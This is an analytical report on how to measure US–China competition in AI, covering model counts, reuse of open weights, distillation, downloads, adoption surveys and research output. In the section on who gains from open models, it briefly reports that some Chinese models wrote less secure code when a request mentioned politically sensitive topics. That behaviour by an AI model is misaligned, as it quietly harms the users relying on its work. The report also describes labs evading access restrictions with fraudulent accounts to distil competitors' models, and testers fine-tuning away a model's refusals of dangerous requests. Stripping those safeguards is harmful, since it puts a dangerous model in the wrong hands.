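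Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that developed each model. It lists GLM-4.6 once because its joint developers, the company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, are both Chinese. When the partners are in different countries, sources assign credit differently. Stanford HAI uses full counting, which credits every country where at least one author's institution is based. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) does the same for models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* applies fractional counting to Epoch AI's data, dividing a joint model's training compute equally among the countries.

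Which country gets credit for Google's models could change the ranking. Stanford HAI credits Google, including London-based Google DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025. If Britain received credit for every Google model with an author in London, it could have had about a dozen and come third, ahead of South Korea. Britain was credited with only one, so Stanford HAI must count nearly all of Google's models as purely American. In practice this assigns models by ownership, although Stanford HAI says it assigns them by where the authors' institutions are.

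Some sources give figures of 59 and 35 for 2025, most likely from a later copy of the same database. Stanford HAI took its copy on February 12, 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years. Both figures are about a sixth higher than Stanford HAI's, so the ratio between the countries barely changes, from 1.67 to 1.69.

The revisions for 2024 were much larger. Stanford HAI's previous survey counted 40 American models and 15 Chinese ones for that year, as Scientific American reported. The 2026 survey counted 50 and 30 for 2025 and found that releases had fallen in every major region, so the revised counts for 2024 must be above 50 and 30. The Next Web (2026) compared the old count for 2024, 15, with the new count for 2025, 30, and wrote that China's count had doubled, when it had fallen.

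The count gives every model the same weight, and three companies (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) account for 42 of the 95 models from 2025. A company that releases many versions therefore adds more to its country's total than one that releases a single better model. Weighting models by training compute would give a very different result. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3.2. Poleg, who adds up training compute by country, finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all of it. But the sum omits models without an estimate. Epoch AI has estimates for most of the leading Chinese open models but for few of the recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the sum probably understates the American share.

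### Building on another country's weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and build a product on the result. In November 2026, a report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) described how three American companies do this with Chinese models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

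Airbnb told two US House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said publicly that the company preferred Qwen to American alternatives because it is "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) quoted that remark in a letter to him in April.

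DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. One is part of a larger system and could take six months to replace, but the company could replace most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Composer 2 counts as American if the credit goes to the company that released it, and as at least partly Chinese if it goes to the company that trained the base model. Splitting the credit fairly would require knowing how much of the model's ability came from each company's training, and none of the usual databases records that.

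Chinese developers have built on American weights too. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's open model Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model and released it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, lists 4.6 million downloads of it by May 2026, compared with 24.7 million for a similar model that DeepSeek built on Qwen. The Llama version counts as Chinese in a tally of downloads by developer and as American in a tally by base model.

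### Distillation

A lab can also borrow from a closed model without having its weights. In distillation, the lab sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against that company's terms.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives the figures for each lab:

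| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, tool use and programming |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security policy. In September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). In July, Beijing had already rejected such accusations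 as baseless and called American threats of sanctions "technological bullying".

Account records can show that a lab collected answers, but not how much its models improved as a result. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives distillation less weight and attributes much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She compares distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which can raise their scores without giving them the same understanding.

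Distillation probably didn't replace most of the training, judging by the amount of data involved. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI. Even ten billion extracted tokens would be only a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token training set. Those tokens could still matter a lot, because the last stages of training use far less data, and good examples of a model working through a long task are scarce.

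The amount of distillation also doesn't match the ranking of the labs. MiniMax accounted for about 80% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported, but the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index in April 2026 came from Moonshot. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own models, and the labs may have used what they collected very differently.

A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the extracted answers and one without, but only the labs have the data to do that. Outsiders could instead watch whether China's lag grows after American companies shut down the accounts. Kimi K3 shortened the lag five months after Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement had no obvious effect. That would be good evidence that Chinese labs don't depend on extraction if the extraction had stopped, but nobody outside the labs knows whether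 it did.

Chinese labs also openly buy training data from American companies. US data-labelling companies sell them about $500 million of it a year, according to a Forbes estimate cited in the House report and reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The usual model counts are not adjusted for foreign training data, whether the lab bought it or took it.

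### Published methods

Ideas cross borders more easily than weights or answers. Nearly all the models discussed here use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many of the largest also use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) but uses 32 billion at a time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) lists it alongside models of the same type from China, France and the United States. In 2025, DeepSeek published a description of how it trained R1 in the journal *Nature*, so American labs can use that method as freely as Chinese labs use the transformer.

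A lab can use a method from a paper without creating an account or downloading anything, and it might not mention the source. Databases of models therefore can't measure this kind of borrowing.

### Measuring how far open models spread

After a lab releases a model's weights, nobody keeps a full record of who runs them. Researchers rely on partial evidence: how often people download a model, how many adapted versions they publish, and how much traffic it receives on services that pass requests to many models.

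Most download figures come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The two largest studies of its data both show China ahead of the United States, but they give very different shares.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 leading language models |
| What counts as a download | At most one per user per day | Any request for the model's files |
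| Period of the shares below | August 2024 to August 2025, new models only | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| China | 17.1% | 56% (1.15 billion) |
| United States | 15.8% | 35% (723 million) |
| Europe | Separate figures for each country | 8% (163 million) |
| No country | 57.6% | – |

Much of the difference comes from the denominators. Longpre and colleagues include image generators, speech models and the many adapted versions that hobbyists upload. For privacy reasons, they assign organisations but not individuals to countries, so more than half of the downloads are not assigned to any country. Leaving those out would raise China's share to 40% and America's to 37%. The House report gives China 41% of downloads over a later year.

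Lambert and Brand count only prominent models that produce text, and assign each to the country where its developer is headquartered. They call this an imperfect proxy, and a few assignments look wrong. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, counts as American, and Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, counts as European. Neither is large enough to affect the totals much.

Automated downloads are a bigger problem, because software tests may fetch the same small model again and again without anyone using it. The tool vLLM does this with OPT-125M, an old Meta model. Longpre and colleagues reduce the effect by counting at most one download per user per day and, for their main results, only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

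Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their download data up to July 2025 but added unfiltered counts from August onwards. China's lead grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026, so nearly all of it arose after the filtering stopped. Other evidence supports the direction of the change, but the size of the lead is less certain than the totals suggest.

The filtering may also explain why the studies rank the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen differently. In the Longpre data, DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had only 128 million by January 2026. Qwen's most popular models are small ones, which automated systems are especially likely to download repeatedly.

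To compare models of different sizes more fairly, Lambert and Brand propose a relative adoption metric (RAM):

RAM = a model's downloads after *t* days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

After 60 days, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and the tenth-ranked model in its size class had about 1.5 million, so its score, the ratio of the two, was about 4. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days. Among the largest models, DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1, while Zhipu's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month. China's lead in total downloads therefore doesn't extend to every model size, and it depends heavily on Qwen, which accounts for about 82% of downloads of Chinese models.

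Downloads can also greatly understate use. Airbnb's assistant handles about 29 million exchanges a year, but Airbnb may have downloaded the model only once. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users, especially in China, get models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

A derivative is a model made by adapting another. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model, and Lambert and Brand use this label to credit each new derivative to the base model's country. China's share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. Building on a model seems closer to a sign of influence than downloading it. But the count gives a student's experiment the same weight as a commercial product, and it omits private derivatives such as Composer 2 and Airbnb's versions of Qwen.

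Longpre and colleagues point out that either the original developer of a model or whoever adapted it could reasonably receive credit for a download. The choice has large effects because lmstudio-community, a volunteer group that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers, had 16.4% of recent downloads. A download of its copy of Qwen counts as Chinese if the original developer gets the credit, but belongs to no country if the group does.

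OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, which is a closer measure of actual use. Among the ten most used open models each month, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. In February, Chinese models passed American ones when open and closed models were counted together. By summer they were processing more than four times as many tokens as American models, according to Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China.

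OpenRouter is one service with a limited group of users, but CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026) presented its February result as global. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini go directly to the companies that make them, so their tokens never pass through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because it overrepresents models that are hard to get elsewhere. They cite other research that found closed models had 80% of all use and 95% of revenue.

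Token counts also depend heavily on price. Sinolytics attributes one jump of about 150% in weekly traffic to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia. At the prices it lists, a million output tokens cost $0.28 from DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 from Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so its tokens cost about seven times as much on average as the rest. China leads on OpenRouter in the amount of text processed, but that lead is weak evidence of the value of the work.

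### Who gains from open models

The House chairmen see the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate way to make other countries dependent. They quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment.

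The opposite view is that Chinese companies pay for the training and foreigners get a free input. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models in the United States and have paid the developers nothing. Chinese experts interviewed by the state-run Global Times came close to this view when they warned that restricting the models would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

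Revenue is the easiest evidence to check, and so far it favours the free-input view, since hosting companies appear to collect most of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models. The chairmen say leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support. The losses could be an investment in future power over customers, or the developers may be unable to charge for something they give away. Moonshot's attempt to charge cloud companies for hosting Kimi K3 should help settle this, because Moonshot has real bargaining power if they pay and little if they move to another open model.

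An early lead does not seem to lock in users of open models. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, and its share of OpenRouter tokens among the leading open models fell from 37% to zero in seven months. But OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so they are a poor guide to companies that have built a model into larger systems. DoorDash's answers suggest that a minority of its uses are of this kind.

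Standards could make it harder for users to switch models. If programmers design their tools mainly for Qwen, developers elsewhere may have to follow Alibaba's conventions. Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives in February 2026 makes that possible, but showing that it has happened would require evidence that the tools work badly with other models. Chinese labs may also benefit from outsiders who test and improve their models without pay, as the technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW. Revenue figures would not include that benefit.

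A model's behaviour can also affect its users. The House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company might run such a model for years without noticing. But users can change behaviour they know about. Bot Mutiny reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model on dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This makes the model more dangerous in the wrong hands and shows how little control Zhipu has over it after release.

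China could also withhold later versions of its models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The harm would depend on how fast models are improving and what alternatives are available. If the best models kept improving at their recent pace, a company that kept using an old model for six months while arranging a replacement would fall about seven points further behind them on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

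It would also need an alternative to switch to. In the latest ranking that the chairmen reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo came out eleven days after their report. The more good alternatives like it there are, the less China could gain by withholding its own models.

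## How widely each country uses AI

Airbnb runs customised Chinese models in the United States. This counts towards China's total when measuring whose models spread, and towards America's when measuring who uses AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks debates about national power give too little weight to the second measure. In his view, a country gains economic power from a major technology mainly by spreading it through its own economy, even if another country invented it.

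### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding's argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which nearly every industry can use. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread and adopt them. A country has a diffusion deficit when its innovation capacity is much stronger than its diffusion capacity.

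In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding drew on the histories of Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union. Before the First World War, Germany led in much of chemistry, but American firms spread machine tools through many industries and the US economy pulled ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods and its growth faded. A ranking by breakthroughs would have placed the United States too low in 1900 and the Soviet Union too high in 1960. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of China's rise also lean too heavily on innovation. But a handful of cases can't settle the matter, and diffusion was not the only difference between these countries. The United States also had a huge domestic market, and the Soviet Union had central planning.

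In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Ding (2023) said his claim was about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Some of those require very few users. An intelligence agency with the best hacking model could gain an advantage even if no other office in the country used AI. A lab can also use its best model to speed up its own research, and might extend its lead before most firms have adopted AI.

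How much a lead in frontier models matters depends on how long it lasts and how many people must use a system before it has much effect. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, while electricity took decades to spread through factories. The US lead therefore probably matters little for long-run growth, but it could matter a great deal in a military crisis.

### Microsoft's ranking

The widest comparison of use comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). In the second quarter of 2026, the worldwide share was 18.8%. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3% and Singapore second with 64.3%, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). The United States came 21st with 33.0%, as reported in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), so by this measure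 its use of AI seems to lag behind its ability to develop it.

The exact rank of the United States means little, because many countries have rates close to the American one. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the United States rose from 24th to 21st by passing Denmark, Germany and Poland, and ended the quarter 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points ahead of them. The gap between the United States and the UAE is far too large for such small differences to explain.

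Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. Microsoft can see which websites and apps people visit on Windows computers, unless they have opted out of sharing the data. It takes the share of these people who visit an AI tool and multiplies it by a factor for how common computers are in the country. This gives a desktop share, *d*. Multiplying *d* by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic gives a mobile share, *m*. The final estimate is

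AI user share = *d* + *m* − *dm*

The last term avoids counting people who use AI on both devices twice, on the assumption that using it on one makes a person no more likely to use it on the other. If *d* and *m* are both 20%, the formula gives 36%, but the true share is only 20% if the same people use AI on their phones and their computers. Misra and colleagues expect a slight overestimate, but the error could be large in countries where most people own both a phone and a computer.

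The computer factor is also partly a convention. Microsoft scales it from 0.1 for the country with the fewest devices per person to 1 for a country at the 90th percentile, as if every working-age adult there had a computer. Changes within one country over time are probably more reliable than the levels.

Microsoft blends a country's figure with the global average where few people share their data, as in parts of Europe. If 60% of a country's tracked users visit AI tools, the global average is 30%, and people there share data at half the usual rate, the blended figure is 45%. Blending understates adoption in countries above the global average and overstates it in those below, so AIport, a technology blog, is only partly right to object that it undercounts adoption.

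A "user" in these figures may hardly use AI at all. Microsoft counts anyone who visited one of 19 tools at least once in the period, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft excludes people with under 90 minutes of computer activity a month, but that activity doesn't have to involve AI.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In early 2025, 10% of working-age Pakistanis used AI, compared with 27% of Germans. Among those with internet access, the figures were 33% in Pakistan and 28% in Germany. Misra and colleagues conclude that lack of access holds poorer countries back more than lack of interest does. However, some of their figures for people with internet access are unreliable. Burundi's is 55%, higher than France's, because it was calculated by dividing a regional average by Burundi's own very low rate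 of internet access.

### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic measures how much people use its Claude models instead of how many people use them. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per person. In 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6% of all use and India for 7.2% (Wanyoike (2026), in *Where people use Claude AI the most*). India's score was 0.27, and dividing 7.2% by 0.27 implies that India had about 27% of the working-age population in the index. India has about 19% of the world's working-age people, so the index must leave out well over a billion people, most of them presumably in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Measured against the same population, the United States scores about 3.6.

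| | Working-age people using AI, early 2025 (Microsoft) | Claude use relative to population, 2025 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 4.6 |
| Canada | 33.5% | 2.9 |
| United States | 26.3% | About 3.6 |
| India | 14.2% | 0.27 |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 0.36 |

The United States is behind Canada in Microsoft's column but ahead of it in Anthropic's, and its lead over India grows from less than two to one to about 13 to one. Part of the reason is that a programmer who works with Claude all day adds far more to Anthropic's total than someone who asks one question a month, while Microsoft counts each as one user. Anthropic's column also covers only Claude, whose customers may differ from those of its competitors.

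Small, rich countries still lead in Claude use per person. Anthropic found Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea at the top. By July 2026 Australia was first, with more than six times the use its population would predict (Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Income explains much of this. A country with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% more use per person, so doubling income goes with about 60% more use.

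Size also affects the comparison, because Singapore is a single city and the United States includes farms and small towns. Per-person use of Claude in Washington, DC, is 3.82 times the US average. If the city were a country, it would score about 14 on the international index, three times Singapore's score.

ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, but country rankings based on its traffic can be just as odd. World Bank researchers ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user, and Misra and colleagues note that Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. In countries that small, a few heavy users can shift the average.

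Virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a person appear to be in another country, distort usage figures most for small countries. If 100,000 people in China reached a blocked service through Singapore, the share of working-age people counted as users would rise by more than two percentage points in Singapore and fall by about a hundredth of a point in China. VPN traffic is the most likely explanation for why the Seychelles scores far above similar countries on Anthropic's index.

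### Business surveys

Ding's theory is about adoption in production, so surveys of firms should test it better than counts of chatbot users, but they are even harder to compare. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2024. In China, just over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026, according to an official report described in 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026). The two figures cover different industries and may use different thresholds for adoption, so the gap isn't evidence that Chinese firms use AI less.

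The size of the firms surveyed also affects the comparison. The US Census Bureau surveys small businesses along with large ones, while the Chinese figure leaves out the smallest manufacturers. If an economy has one company of 1,000 people and 99 companies of ten people each, and only the large company uses AI, the adoption rate is 1% of firms, but that company employs about half of all workers. None of these percentages shows whether a company has reorganised its work around AI or only bought a few subscriptions.

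### China's 700 million users

Estimates for China differ more than for any other large country. Misra and colleagues found that the share of working-age Chinese who used AI rose from 8% to 20%, or about 195 million people, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body for internet statistics, counted 515 million users in June 2025 (Newsgd, *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*). Its count reached 602 million by the end of the year and passed 700 million, just over half the population, in the first half of 2026 (王, 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*).

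CNNIC divides the number of AI users by the whole population, while Microsoft divides it by the number of people aged 15 to 64. Microsoft's numbers imply that China has about 975 million people in that age group. Dividing 700 million users by 975 million gives 72%, which would put China between the UAE and Singapore. If a tenth of those users were outside the age group, the share would be about 65%, level with Singapore's. Yet China is not in the top 25 of Microsoft's ranking for early 2026, so its share there was below Italy's 30.2%.

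Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. The 19 tools it tracks include DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen chatbot but not Doubao, reportedly the most popular chatbot in China, with more than 100 million daily users according to AIport. Microsoft also has little data on phone use, and it acknowledges that its Chinese data are incomplete.

The official count is probably too high. CNNIC has long defined an internet user as any resident aged six or over who went online in the past half-year, and a similar definition for AI would include people who tried a chatbot once. Its reports also describe AI use in search and smart devices, where people may not choose to use it. A survey that broad would most likely find that far more than 33% of Americans use AI, so it would be unfair to compare CNNIC's figure for China with Microsoft's for the United States. The number of users is easier to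 judge than the share. Even by Microsoft's low estimate, China had more than three times as many users as the United States in mid-2025, because it has more than four times as many working-age people.

In Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, an interviewer asked Ding whether China might be closing its diffusion deficit. User counts don't show whether it is, because the most common use is asking a chatbot questions, which 76% of users do. According to 央视新闻, 32.5% use AI for work summaries, meeting notes or presentations, which would be about 230 million people. That figure is a better sign of diffusion in Ding's sense, though it doesn't measure gains in output.

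### Using other countries' AI

Ten of the 19 tools in Microsoft's published list are American, four are Chinese, three are Russian, one is French and one is South Korean. None comes from the two leading countries, the UAE and Singapore, so everyone Microsoft counts as an AI user there is using a foreign tool. The UAE develops its own models, but its 73.3% excludes people who use only those.

Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are citizens of other countries, so most of the AI use that the location rule counts for the UAE would count for India, Pakistan and other countries under an origin rule. The UAE's 73.3% also represents a small number of users, at most eight million, because the country has only about 11 million people.

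Who owns the model may not matter much for economic growth. An accountant in Dubai who uses an American model to finish a report in half the time produces more in Dubai, even though the subscription counts as American revenue. But the supplier can raise its prices or withdraw the service, so a country where many firms depend on foreign AI is more vulnerable in a dispute. Open weights reduce this risk, because a supplier can't recall copies that users already have. China is less exposed to foreign model companies because more than 90% of its AI users choose domestic models first, according to a CNNIC survey reported by China Daily (2025).

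A country can lead in AI by supplying models that people in other countries use. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes the United States and China competing to get their models adopted abroad, with DeepSeek gaining ground in Africa. A new DeepSeek user in Ethiopia raises Ethiopia's adoption rate but not China's. Microsoft's rankings do not measure this kind of influence because they do not break down each country's users by which country's tools they use.

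## Papers, citations and patents

Research papers state where their authors work, and every patent names the office that granted it, so both look easier to assign to a country than the users of a chatbot. China produces more of both than the United States. The main figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey are:

| | Period | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
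| Citations to AI publications | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| The year's 100 most cited AI papers | 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.2 |
| Citations to AI patents | 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.6 |

China's lead shrinks when the measure is influence instead of quantity, and in two rows it reverses. Some of this contrast is because the rows also cover different periods and assign work to countries in different ways.

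### Papers without a country

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) credits China with 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patents. Those figures are for 2023 and come from the previous year's survey, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

Among AI papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2% in both years, while the United States' share rose from 11.6% to 12.0%. The apparent drop of more than five percentage points in China's share of all AI papers, from one year's survey to the next, is almost certainly due to missing country data. The share of papers with no known country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, probably because of changes in the underlying database, OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific papers.

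This correction assumes that addresses are missing equally often for every country, which may be wrong. Stanford HAI lists papers signed by a group as one cause of missing addresses, and AI companies sometimes sign their technical reports as a team.

The denominator is also unusual, because it must be the total number of credits rather than the number of papers. Stanford HAI uses full counting, which gives each country with an author on a paper one full credit. Shares of papers would then add up to more than 100%, but the published shares add up to exactly 100%. The proportion of papers with at least one author in China is therefore somewhat higher than the published 17.8%.

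### Which papers count as AI

Stanford HAI starts with computer science papers in English and uses software to find AI topics in their titles and abstracts. It counted about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, or 41% of all computer science publications. The method leaves out anything Chinese researchers publish in Chinese, and it can miss papers that apply AI in other fields, such as the social sciences.

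Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* uses the same database but relies on OpenAlex's own AI label, includes only articles and drops those with no known country. In 2025, China appeared on about twice as many articles as the United States, a slightly smaller lead than Stanford HAI found.

Counting only papers from leading conferences changes the order. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 such conferences between 2000 and 2024, fewer than half as many as Stanford HAI counts for a single year. In 2020–24 the United States accounted for 34.6% of the international collaboration at these conferences and China for 29.8%, which Li and colleagues say is broadly in line with the countries' shares of the papers. The two countries are therefore roughly level at conferences that reject most submissions,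 while China has more than twice the United States' total when all publications are counted.

### The most cited papers

In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, the average American paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. (Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.73 for the United States and 1.16 for China.) Among the 100 most cited papers, the number from the United States fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number from China rose from 33 to 41.

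The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a defence think tank in Canberra, finds a much larger Chinese lead. Its Critical Technology Tracker counts the papers in the most cited 10% of each field over five years. For 2021–25, China came first in 69 of 74 technologies, including natural language processing, where the United States had narrowly led in the previous update. ASPI now rates the risk of a Chinese monopoly in machine learning as "high", which means that China has more than three times as many of these papers as the next country and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions.

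China can produce far more good papers while the United States keeps a slight lead in the very best known, because the top 10% of a field contains thousands of papers, whereas 100 papers are only about 0.04% of the number Stanford HAI counted in 2024. The sources also differ in coverage. ASPI uses Web of Science, whose core collection covers journals and conferences but not preprints, which are papers posted online without formal review. Stanford HAI's list includes preprints such as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, so ASPI's method misses some of the American companies' best-known work.

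"Monopoly" seems the wrong word for a lead in published papers, because a country that publishes a method can no longer keep it from others. ASPI's argument that research effort points to a country's future technological level is still plausible.

The American lead in the top 100 is fragile too. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. If six of those had no author in mainland China, counting Hong Kong as Chinese would put China ahead. According to the survey's appendix, Stanford HAI also assigns the organisations behind these 100 papers to the country of their headquarters. The top 100 is therefore counted by ownership, while the count of all papers uses the location of the authors' institutions. A paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing or Google DeepMind in London could count as American in the top 100, even if nobody in the United States worked on it.

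Citations also depend partly on how many researchers might cite a paper. If researchers mostly cite colleagues in their own country, a country with more researchers will get more citations for work of the same quality. Stanford HAI finds this kind of home bias in patents.

### Counting one paper four ways

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of international collaboration by Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, can serve as the worked example. Gallo lists institutions in Budapest and Copenhagen, Di Clemente lists institutions in London and Turin, and Lengyel lists institutions only in Budapest. Di Clemente's London employer, Northeastern University London, belongs to Northeastern University in Boston.

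| Method | Hungary | Denmark | UK | Italy | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting, by location | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fractional, divided among authors | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional, divided among countries | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Full counting, by headquarters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, each author gets a third of the paper, and Gallo and Di Clemente each split their third between two countries. Hungary gets all of Lengyel's third and half of Gallo's, which adds up to half the paper. The last row replaces Britain with the United States, although none of the three authors lists an American address. To apply the origin rule, we would need to know where each author grew up or took a first degree, which papers don't state.

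Fractional counting still shows a large shift towards China when applied to a whole field. Hung (2025) used it on OpenAlex data and found that the combined US and EU share of AI publications fell from over 57% in 2000 to less than 25% in 2025.

For the 100 most cited papers, the choice between full and fractional counting could decide which country comes first. The ten places with the most papers have 155 credits in total. Fractional counting splits one credit per paper among countries, so it would remove at least 35% of them. Each country's loss would depend on how many of its researchers' co-authors work elsewhere. To take invented percentages, if the United States kept 60% of its 46 credits and China kept 70% of its 41, China would lead by 28.7 to 27.6. Stanford HAI publishes the list of papers, so anyone could work out the real percentages.

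### Papers by American and Chinese authors together

Papers written jointly by institutions in the United States and China are a small part of AI research. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, Knight used an AI coding tool to find such papers at one of the largest machine learning conferences. He found 141 among the 5,290 papers in 2025 (2.7%), compared with 134 among 4,497 in 2024 (3.0%). The number rose slightly and the share fell slightly, but neither change is large enough to show a trend.

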